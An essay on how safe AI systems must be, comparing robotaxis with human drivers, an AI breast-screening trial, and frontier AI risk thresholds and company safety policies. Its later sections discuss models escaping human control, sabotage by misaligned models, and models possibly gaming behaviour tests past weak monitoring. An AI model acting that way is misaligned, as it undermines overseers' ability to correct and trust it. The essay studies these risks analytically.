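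The safety charity RoSPA is among those who want automated vehicles to be safer than a careful human driver. In *Automated vehicles* (2025), it argues that this standard should be "a floor, not a ceiling", because even careful people have momentary lapses and a machine with better sensors and constant attention ought to drive more safely.

The government kept the first option. It reasons that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way. When the government asked people to describe a better-than-careful driver, many listed behaviours that others had used to describe a careful one. A higher standard would also add British requirements to the UN ones, which could delay the vehicles and any reduction in deaths they would bring.

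The document rejects a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the near future. Crash rates vary by type of road, and police records in some areas have been unreliable. Collision figures also become available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle, but the minister needs them beforehand.

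Examiners would therefore judge how the vehicle behaves, for example whether it anticipates hazards and adapts to bad weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping, modelled on a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

This is practical, but it depends on the government's openly stated assumption that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will, as a group, be as safe as careful drivers. A driving test works for people partly because anyone who can pass it also knows things it doesn't check, such as that a bus is one object. Software can perform every manoeuvre in the test perfectly and still lack that sort of knowledge. The yearly reports on the fleet's performance, which the Act requires, will have to show whether the assumption holds.

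### Waymo's record on American roads

The best evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, mostly from its own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers every mile that the company's taxis drove without anyone at the wheel up to January 2025. It appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

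The study compares crash records rather than assigning trips at random to Waymo or human drivers, so the result depends on how fairly the researchers built the human benchmark. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the federal road safety agency, and human crashes from police records. They counted only passenger vehicles, on the kinds of road and in the places where Waymo operates, and adjusted for how much the taxis drive in busier and more dangerous parts of a city. They also raised the count of injury crashes for human drivers, because people don't report every crash to the police.

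Compared with this benchmark, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. They had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. The largest reduction was at junctions, where they had 96% fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more common with Waymo, though for the rarer types the study could have missed a moderate increase.

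Insurance data also suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. In a 2024 study, Di Lillo and colleagues, from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Human drivers would have produced about 78 claims for property damage and 26 for injuries over that distance, while Waymo had 9 and 2. Claims are a useful check because they don't depend on police reports, although Waymo supplied the data on its own cars.

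The newest figure is Waymo's own estimate that its taxis had prevented 841 injuries over 271 million miles by September 2026, or about 3 per million miles. This estimate depends on the benchmark just as much as the peer-reviewed study does. The benchmark favours Waymo because it includes drunk drivers and old cars with worn brakes, so it describes the average human driver rather than the careful one in the UN and British rules. Waymo's record also includes hardly any driving in snow.

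In 2022 Waymo researchers compared the company's software with a model of a careful driver, one who is never impaired and always watches the road, in simulations of real fatal crashes in Arizona. When another road user caused the danger, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The software's lead over this driver is far smaller than its lead over the average driver, and the comparison covers only simulated crashes.

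On deaths, the data can't yet say much. At the national rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been expected to produce:

56.7 million miles × 1.02 / 100 million ≈ 0.6 deaths

271 million miles × 1.02 / 100 million ≈ 2.8 deaths

A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about a 56% chance of covering the first distance without a death, and a 6% chance of covering the second, 271 million miles. Even a clean record over the longer distance would therefore have fallen just short of the usual standard of proof, which requires that chance to be below 5%. The record isn't clean either, if every fatal crash involving a Waymo counts. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. A careful driver in the Waymo's place could not have prevented that. But a study that leaves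 out crashes that were someone else's fault has to do the same for the human drivers, and police records often lack the detail needed.

The national rate is a rough guide because it includes fast rural roads, where Waymo barely operates. Serious injuries have fallen, so deaths probably have too, but the size of that drop is unknown.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

Medical researchers can randomly assign people to the old system or the new one, which road safety researchers can't do. The Swedish MASAI trial did this with 105,934 women who came for breast screening in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI program first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The AI therefore replaced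 most of the second readings, but a radiologist still read every mammogram.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers were either missed at screening or not yet detectable, and they tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

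| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it only had to show that the new method wasn't worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, which here was 20%. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI passed because the upper limit of the confidence interval is below 1.20. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

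The margin is in effect a risk acceptance criterion. A 20% increase on the control group's rate would mean about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. The researchers accepted that the trial might not rule out a smaller increase, partly because the benefit was large. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists are scarce. Read strictly, GAMAB allows no such margin. But no finite trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal, so anyone who wants evidence that a system is "at least as good" has to specify how much worse it could be and still qualify.

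The table also shows that radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the drop in interval cancers should have been much closer to 76. Some would have caused symptoms more than two years later, and finding those early may help a great deal. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years and many more women. It also tested only one AI program in one country, with radiologists who already read mammograms for a living.

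Still, this is much stronger evidence than anything available for driving. Chance decided which women had the AI, so the benchmark needed no adjusting.

### The average driver or the careful one

Supporters of using the average driver as the baseline argue that if self-driving cars crash less than people do on average, replacing people with them will reduce crashes. This holds only if the cars replace a typical mix of drivers.

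Take 100 drivers who all cover the same distance. Ninety are careful and have 0.5 serious crashes per million miles. The other ten drink or text at the wheel and have 5.5. The average is 1.0, and a new self-driving car has 0.8. If all 100 people switch, each having driven a million miles a year, crashes fall from 100 a year to 80. If only the ten dangerous drivers switch, crashes fall to 53. But if the ninety careful drivers switch and the dangerous ones don't, the total is:

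90 × 0.8 + 10 × 5.5 = 127

The roads have become more dangerous, although every car sold was safer than the average driver. This may well happen, because cautious people are the most likely to buy a car for its safety. A car as safe as the careful drivers, at 0.5, could not raise the total, whoever bought it. That is the best reason for the British choice, and it is why a single standard can serve both of the Act's aims.

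Comparing a robotaxi with a human-driven car doesn't cover people who weren't driving before. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that trains and buses are far safer than cars with human drivers. A robotaxi as safe as those cars would increase the risk to every passenger it attracted from a bus, and public transport could lose the fares it needs to keep running. The right baseline is whatever people would otherwise have used, which may be another machine or nothing. For a general-purpose model, that baseline is often hard to identify. This difficulty arises in debates about "marginal risk".

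The average can be the right baseline where the user has no better option. A rural clinic with no radiologist gains from an AI program that reads scans less well than a specialist, as long as it reads them better than the nurse who would otherwise do it. The same program would be worse than the specialists it replaced in a teaching hospital.

### A better total with new victims

Both GAMAB and the positive risk balance judge a system by its total risk, which can fall even as the risk to some people rises. Suppose a health service X-rays the chests of 90,000 adults and 10,000 children a year, and its doctors miss something serious in 1 scan in 1,000. An AI program trained mostly on adults would halve the miss rate for adults but double it for children.

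| Who reads the scans | Missed in adults | Missed in children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| AI | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| AI for adults, doctors for children | 45 | 10 | 55 |

The AI cuts the total by 35%, so it passes both tests. But it raises a child's risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and the children get nothing in return. Their parents could reasonably refuse it even though the total falls.

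The last row is better for everyone, and the service would never have found it by looking only at totals. This is a good reason to report results by group, even for someone who cares only about the number of people harmed. On the road, each group often can't be given the driver that is safer for it. A city can't have software drive a car to protect its passengers while a person drives the same car to protect the pedestrians in front of it. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, and they expect many people to find that unacceptable.

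Refusing such a system would spare some pedestrians, but a larger number of passengers would die because the old cars stayed in use. This is a serious argument for judging by total deaths, and nobody can avoid choosing between the two groups. Still, the passengers chose to travel by car and benefit from it, whereas the pedestrians would face a new danger for other people's convenience. Germany's commission made a similar distinction. It allowed programming that reduces the total number of injuries, but held that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who take no part in creating them.

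A rule that no group's risk may ever rise would be too strict. Anyone can keep dividing people into smaller groups until one does worse, and some will do worse by chance. Of 40 groups tested at the usual 5% level, two on average would look harmed even if the system harmed nobody. Under the British draft, vehicles should avoid any "disproportionate increase in risk to any group", which leaves room for judgement and for argument about what is disproportionate.

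Koopman and Widen's other complaint is that improving overall safety does not excuse unlawful or negligent conduct. Suppose a study found that cars which roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions are hit from behind less often, and are safer overall as a result. The cars would still break the law each time they did this. If one of them hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect, its maker would face a negligence claim, and the study would be a poor defence. An American recall covered a driving system that behaved in a similar way, with software that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

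Courts treat people this way too. A surgeon who operates drunk and injures a patient can't defend themselves by showing that their results over the year were better than average, because the court considers whether this patient received proper care. Koopman and Widen note that American safety regulators similarly order recalls over particular defects and have not historically weighed those defects against the vehicle's overall record.

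Machines also make mistakes that people almost never make. One robotaxi drove into the back of an articulated bus because it had tracked only the front half. Others drove into wet concrete or dragged fallen power lines down the street. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, often because a car had stopped when its software could not determine what to do. Nobody could show that these incidents had injured anyone, so a comparison of crash rates would miss nearly all of them. Unlike human drivers, robotaxis can also fail as a group, as happened when a crowded phone network left a number of them stranded together.

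Koopman and Widen conclude that safety should mean meeting a set of constraints rather than minimising total risk. A positive risk balance could be one constraint, alongside limits on the risk to particular groups and a duty to obey traffic law.

A fixed constraint can cause deaths, though, and they accept that some of their own constraints might reduce overall safety. The case for keeping such a constraint is strong when it protects people who can't avoid the risk, or keeps a car predictable to those around it. The case is much weaker when the constraint only makes the machine behave as a person would. If an odd-looking manoeuvre clearly saved lives and put no group in more danger, it would be better to change the traffic law to allow it.

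Unfamiliar errors are harder for other people to catch. A nurse knows roughly which mistakes doctors make, and a cyclist knows roughly how drivers behave when they haven't seen a bicycle. Until people learn which mistakes an AI system tends to make, they are less able to protect themselves and each other from them, and tests of the system alone won't measure that loss of safety. Being unfamiliar doesn't make an error worse in itself, though. A woman whose cancer the AI missed is no worse off than one whose cancer a tired radiologist missed.

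### When the old system changes

Under GAMAB, the required level of safety rises each time a safer system enters service. Once the driverless metro with 3 deaths per 100 million journeys is running, it becomes the reference for the next one. A design with 5 deaths per 100 million journeys then fails, even though it would once have been a great improvement.

A benchmark based on human drivers should rise in the same way, because human driving changes. The insurance study of Waymo also compared it with newer cars only, many of which brake automatically in an emergency. Against these, Waymo's advantage shrank slightly, from 88% to 86% for property damage and from 92% to 90% for injuries. Policy could move the baseline much further. Britain aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on its roads by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. If it succeeds, a vehicle that is only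 as safe as the drivers of 2024 will be almost three times as dangerous as the traffic around it in 2035. The British Act deals with this by requiring roads to be safer than they "would otherwise be", a comparison that has to be made again each year.

Developers can object that they need a fixed target to design for, and that raising the standard just before release would penalize them for someone else's progress. That is a reason to fix the standard for a given model when it goes on sale, but not to keep the same standard for the next model. Software updates also weaken the objection, because they let a company improve cars it sold years ago.

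A new AI system may also make the system it replaces worse. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish endoscopists who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% a few months afterwards. The study was observational, and other changes may explain part of the fall. But if doctors do lose skill this way, comparing the AI with current unaided doctors will make it look better each year even if it hasn't improved. A hospital should instead compare it with how doctors performed before it was introduced.

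When machines take over a task completely, there is no longer a human baseline to judge them against. Modern lifts, for example, are not compared with lift operators. If driverless cars ever do most of the driving, regulators will have to compare them with each other or go back to asking what risk is tolerable.

### Why people demand more of machines

Most people don't think a machine is safe enough if it is only slightly safer than a person. Liu, Yang and Xu, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), asked 499 people whether they would accept traffic risks of various sizes, telling some that the cars drove themselves and others that people drove them. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally tolerable. Half of the respondents wanted a traffic risk about a hundred times lower than the present one.

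Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) looked for the causes in three studies with 4,566 participants and found two. People trust an algorithm less than a person who performs equally well, and most people think they drive better than average, so a car that beats the average driver still seems to them worse than their own driving. Both tendencies were hard to change. They concluded that companies may be wrong to sell self-driving cars mainly on safety, since hardly any achievable level of safety will impress people who think this way.

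Later work suggests that people also apply this higher standard when they assign blame. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) told 2,677 people about accidents in which another driver was entirely at fault. Participants still held the maker of a self-driving car more liable than a human driver in the same position. The self-driving car caught their attention, and they imagined ways it might have avoided the crash. They thought less about what an innocent human driver could have done differently.

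Some of this is bias, since people can't all be better than the typical driver. But most can be better than the mean, as the ninety careful drivers were in the example above. For them, a car that is 20% safer than the mean is more dangerous than driving themselves, so they are right to want the careful driver as the standard. In workshops run for the British government, people accepted that standard more readily once they understood that it is higher than the average.

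There are other good reasons to ask more of a robotaxi than of a human driver. Its passengers have almost no control over their own risk, whereas a driver has some. A mistake in a software update endangers people in every city where the fleet operates, not just those near one car, as a driver's bad habit does. A company can also correct an error in all its cars at once, which no government can do with human drivers, so it has less of an excuse for leaving the error uncorrected.

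None of these reasons justifies requiring the cars to be a hundred times safer than careful drivers before they are allowed on the road. If careful drivers would kill 1,000 people in a year and the machines would kill 300, a regulator that waits until the machines would kill only 10 accepts 700 avoidable deaths for each year of delay. People can refuse to ride in a robotaxi for any reason, but a pedestrian crossing in front of one can't opt out of the risk, so the risk to people outside the vehicle needs a limit that doesn't depend on how willing passengers are to ride.

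## Acceptable risk for general-purpose AI models

A robotaxi replaces a human driver, so regulators know it has to be safer than human drivers. A general-purpose model has no single baseline like this, because people use it for many different tasks and would have done different things without it. The same model might repair a hospital's software, draft a letter to a landlord and tell a teenager how much paracetamol is dangerous. Without it, one of those users would have asked an expert, another would have searched the web, and the third might have asked nobody.

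Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models have kept the list of harms manageable by writing safety policies that deal mainly with catastrophes. The policies typically cover a few kinds, such as attacks with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. Someone still has to decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable, and whether a developer is responsible for all of that risk or only for the risk its own model adds.

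### Thresholds for ability and for risk

Most of these companies set capability thresholds instead of stating a tolerable level of risk. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards before going further. For example, if tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the developer must protect the model's files from theft and make it refuse such requests. OpenAI has a threshold for models that speed up AI research, which is reached when an advance like the one from its model o1 to its successor o3 takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months.

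Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm directly. A risk threshold might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. Lawmakers also use compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure but the least informative about harm. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look.

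Ability is a better guide than compute, but it is only one part of risk. Suppose 20 groups a year try to get a model's help with a biological attack. One in 50 gets past the safeguards, and one in 20 of those carries out the attack:

20 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years

Then the model becomes cheaper and 100 groups try. The expected number of attacks rises to 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. The risk is five times as high, but the model crosses no capability threshold because its abilities haven't changed. A developer can also make the opposite error and heavily restrict an ability that hardly anyone could misuse, because other obstacles would stop them. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was.

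Without a common measure of risk, a developer may unknowingly set a strict threshold for cyberattacks and a lax one for biological weapons. Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards become harder to justify when developers don't tie them to a particular accident or attack. Tests of ability are also of little use for assessing harms to rights, since even a model with weak abilities can discriminate.

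Developers base safety decisions on a model's capabilities because they can test these, whereas estimates of catastrophic risk are very unreliable. Koessler and colleagues suggest using both. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is tolerable. It would then trace the ways a model could contribute to a disaster and work out the level of capability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests its models against it to make everyday decisions. This order seems right because a capability threshold that isn't derived from a tolerable level of risk still implies one, but outsiders can't tell what it is.

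### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and some baseline risk. If a would-be poisoner can find the same recipe in a library, refusing to provide it protects nobody and may hinder a toxicologist's work. Criminals attacked computers long before language models existed, so it would be odd to hold a developer responsible for all such attacks.

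Koessler and colleagues accept this reasoning for existing dangers that AI makes worse, rather than new ones it creates, such as a model acting against its developer. They want the increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, with earlier states of the world, with their own previous models and with competitors' models. Suppose that 25% of novices who use a new model can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure:

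| Baseline | Novices who succeed at the baseline | Marginal effect of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and other existing tools | 5% | +20 percentage points |
| Help from a human expert | 40% | −15 points |
| The developer's previous model | 20% | +5 points |
| A competitor's best model | 24% | +1 point |

The figures are invented, but a developer with real ones could describe the same model as a grave danger or as hardly any change, depending on the baseline. The expert is the least sensible baseline here, because few terrorists know a virologist who would help them. A comparison with web search shows how much AI has changed the danger. The competitor's model is the relevant baseline for judging what would happen if this one company held back, provided that novices can get access to the competitor's model.

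That last comparison is legitimate for a single decision, but it goes wrong when everyone uses it. Suppose the chance of a certain kind of catastrophe is 0.1% a year before the first model is released. Companies then release ten models, one after another. Each company compares its model with the riskiest one already available and releases it if the yearly risk rises by no more than a fifth.

| After release | Chance of catastrophe per year | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the start |
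|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | – | – |
| 1 | 0.12% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 0.17% | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 0.21% | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 7 | 0.36% | 1.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 10 | 0.62% | 1.2 times | 6.2 times |

Every release passes, yet the yearly risk is now more than six times the original. If it stays at that level, the chance of a catastrophe within a decade is about 6%, compared with 1% at the original level. The tenth release alone adds 0.10 percentage points, as much as the entire yearly risk before the first release. Limiting each increase in absolute terms would slow this growth but not stop it. If each release could add at most 0.02 percentage points, ten releases could still triple the original risk. A ceiling of twice the original risk would have blocked the fourth release.

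Ziosi and colleagues, following Alaga and Chen, call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They warn that the total risk could grow undetected because companies use different baselines and nobody adds up the increases.

The increase in risk from a single release can even be zero. If ten companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, an attacker who used one company's model would otherwise have used another's. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act, and by that test no single company caused any harm, even though the ten releases together caused all of the added risk.

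### Europe's code and the clauses about rivals

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter must define measurable tiers for each of the main systemic risks. The tiers must be based on the model's capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. At least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

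Signatories must also explain why their use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. They must leave a safety margin for flawed tests and later improvements, and may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Like Article 9, the Code requires the company to set the acceptable level of risk and defend it. The Code doesn't specify a level itself.

The Code also has lighter requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators to test for the risk in question. To qualify, the new model must not introduce a materially different way for the harm to happen. It must score no higher on relevant quick tests, within a negligible margin of error, and have no known differences from the reference model that could foreseeably raise the risk. The developer must also know enough about the reference model, so in practice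 it is usually one of the developer's own.

None of the ten imaginary releases would qualify, because each is a fifth riskier than the last. The Code's comparison is therefore much stricter than those that let risk build up through a series of small increases. Its weakness is that a model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full risk assessment, provided there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

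Company policies have gone further in tying safety to what rivals do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found clauses that do this at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself if another developer built a model with dangerous abilities and lacked equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that the extra risk "attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's policy of April 2025 allowed a similar adjustment with more conditions. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

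Meta promised to stop developing a model if its safeguards failed, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The promise would therefore not apply if another company had a model that could enable the same catastrophe.

Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 with Version 3, which separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaint that this version abandons commitments to slow down or stop, whatever others do, when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that a company can raise the industry's standards far more effectively when it is at the frontier.

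Amodei is right that if a careful developer stops alone, customers may move to a less careful one. But Koessler and colleagues describe how this reasoning can lead companies to behave recklessly, partly because each expects the others to. Of these clauses, OpenAI's condition about overall risk protects best against that, but it would work only if someone outside the company checked the risk estimate.

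### Fixed limits for catastrophe

The alternative is to set a limit on catastrophic risk that doesn't depend on what competitors do. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators choose the categories of catastrophe and a maximum probability for each. Developers would then have to show that their activities keep each risk below its maximum, and regulators would not need to prove that a model was dangerous.

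The paper offers some numbers as illustrations:

- 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, and the same for a widespread loss of control that might lead to human extinction;
- 1 in 10,000 for widespread, significant increases in discrimination;
- 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock for which society has not prepared.

The reasoning behind them is simply that worse outcomes should be less likely. The table gives no period, so a reader can't tell whether 1 in 100,000 applies to a year or to a model's whole lifetime. That limit also seems to apply to each developer separately, so if ten developers each reached it, the total risk would be about 1 in 10,000.

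The effect of a risk limit depends on its scope, as the rules for American rocket launches show. Regulators once set three separate limits, of 30 in a million each, for harm from debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The permitted total rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but any one hazard could now account for more of it. A regulator could set one limit for all frontier AI and divide it among developers, much as aviation authorities divide the risk of a crash among an aircraft's systems.

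Koessler and colleagues describe how regulators elsewhere have chosen their limits on acceptable risk. Some look at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, but most seem to copy other industries. Copying works tolerably well for the risk to one person, where many regulators use one in a million a year, but badly for large accidents. The frequency regulators accept for an event that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion a year.

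A few regulators compare harms with benefits. In shipping, they calculated aviation's economic benefit per death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. For AI, this method could make the risk limit too strict, because the largest benefits may be scientific discoveries that hardly appear in anyone's revenue. It could also make the limit too lax, because a company can earn a great deal from a product that does little good.

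According to the writer Pearl Buck's 1959 account, the physicist Arthur Compton would have halted work on the atomic bomb if the chance of its destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. Buck didn't report why he chose that figure. With today's population of about 8 billion, a three-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to about 24,000 expected deaths.

By the same arithmetic, a limit of 1 in 100,000 looks lenient for loss of control. Applied to human extinction, it would permit 80,000 expected deaths each time the risk was taken. As a yearly probability, 1 in 100,000 is also the upper limit that Britain's nuclear regulator sets for an accident that kills 100 or more people. Anyone who thinks larger disasters should be rarer would want a much lower limit for human extinction.

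A fixed limit also has a serious problem, because no single developer controls the total risk. Suppose other companies have already pushed the total over the limit, and one of them has published a dangerous model for anyone to download. If a regulator then refuses a careful company's model that adds almost no risk, users will turn to the dangerous one. The fairest solution is probably to give each developer a share of the limit, measured from a fixed date before the dangerous models existed. Each company's marginal risk would still count, but a rival's recklessness would no longer increase the risk it was allowed to add.

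### What companies have actually committed to

No frontier developer had published a limit of this kind by December 2025, when Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve companies. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scoring gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions. A policy scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it met in an exemplary way. It scored lower for saying that the company "may" do something than for saying that it will. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more reviewed it.

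| | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% |

The scores for stating a risk tolerance were lower still. Meta had 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. Several companies had described the disasters they wanted to prevent. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism, xAI specified more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion of damage. But no company combined a severity with a probability, so none had said how likely such a disaster would have to be for the company to withhold a model. Google DeepMind explicitly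 set no risk acceptance criteria for misaligned models, because it regarded its thresholds for them as exploratory.

No company documented how it set its risk tolerance, and none sought the public's views on it. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as in the number of capable attackers. They could therefore miss the fivefold increase in the biological attacks example.

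These scores measure companies' written promises, not the safety of their models, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than on paper. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its policy had promised. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding. SaferAI created it and did the scoring, and had also helped write the policy of G42, one of the twelve companies. Still, the finding on risk tolerance hardly depends on the marking scheme, since anyone can check whether the policies state a probability.

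The scores also predate version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company publishes regular reports on the risk from its models. These reports give outsiders much more to examine than a list of promises. But the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company has already revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

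In an April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues list the missing link to actual harm and the accumulation of risk across companies among the field's open problems. They classify the first as a conflict with established risk management and the second as a failure to put it into practice. The second classification seems too generous to current risk management practice, because established methods were designed for one plant or one aircraft at a time, and no company has the information to add up the risks from all companies.

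### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

The dispute over fixed limits is largely about whether anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe well enough to apply them. There have been no AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Koessler and colleagues add that developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them, so neither has all the information.

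One method is to break a disaster into stages and ask different experts about each. For a biological attack, the stages might be forming the idea, obtaining the pathogen, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Multiplying the five probabilities gives the overall estimate, but it can also multiply the errors. If each could be wrong by a factor of 3 and all were wrong in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of:

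3⁵ = 243

With an estimate of 1 in a million, the true risk could then be anywhere from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 240 million. A limit of 1 in 100,000 lies well inside that range.

Loss of control is harder still, because experts don't agree on the stages. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk, even for the next few months.

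Anthropic expresses its own risk assessments in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still support "very low".

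The argument behind that rating is a chain of verbal judgements. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they do, it considers catastrophic harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose a reader takes the first phrase to mean a 2% chance and the second a 60% chance. The chance of a misalignment whose harm nobody mitigates is then:

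2% × 40% = 0.8%

That is 800 times the limit of 1 in 100,000. The real risk could be far smaller, because a misaligned model might lack the ability to cause a catastrophe or never try. Another reader could choose different percentages. But a company that rates a risk as "low" in this way has not shown that it would meet a numerical limit, or even come close.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the claim in October 2026. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods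 would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Even so, these outside reviewers agreed with the report's conclusion but were unconvinced by much of the argument for it. METR had reacted similarly to another part of Anthropic's February report, which rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating.

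It can also be uncertain whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In November, METR looked at automated research again, this time with much greater access to Anthropic's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Koessler and colleagues preferred to rely on capability thresholds because tests of ability are less uncertain than estimates of risk. That is probably still true, but the difference in uncertainty may be smaller than it was in 2024, now that the abilities in question include speeding up a whole company's research.

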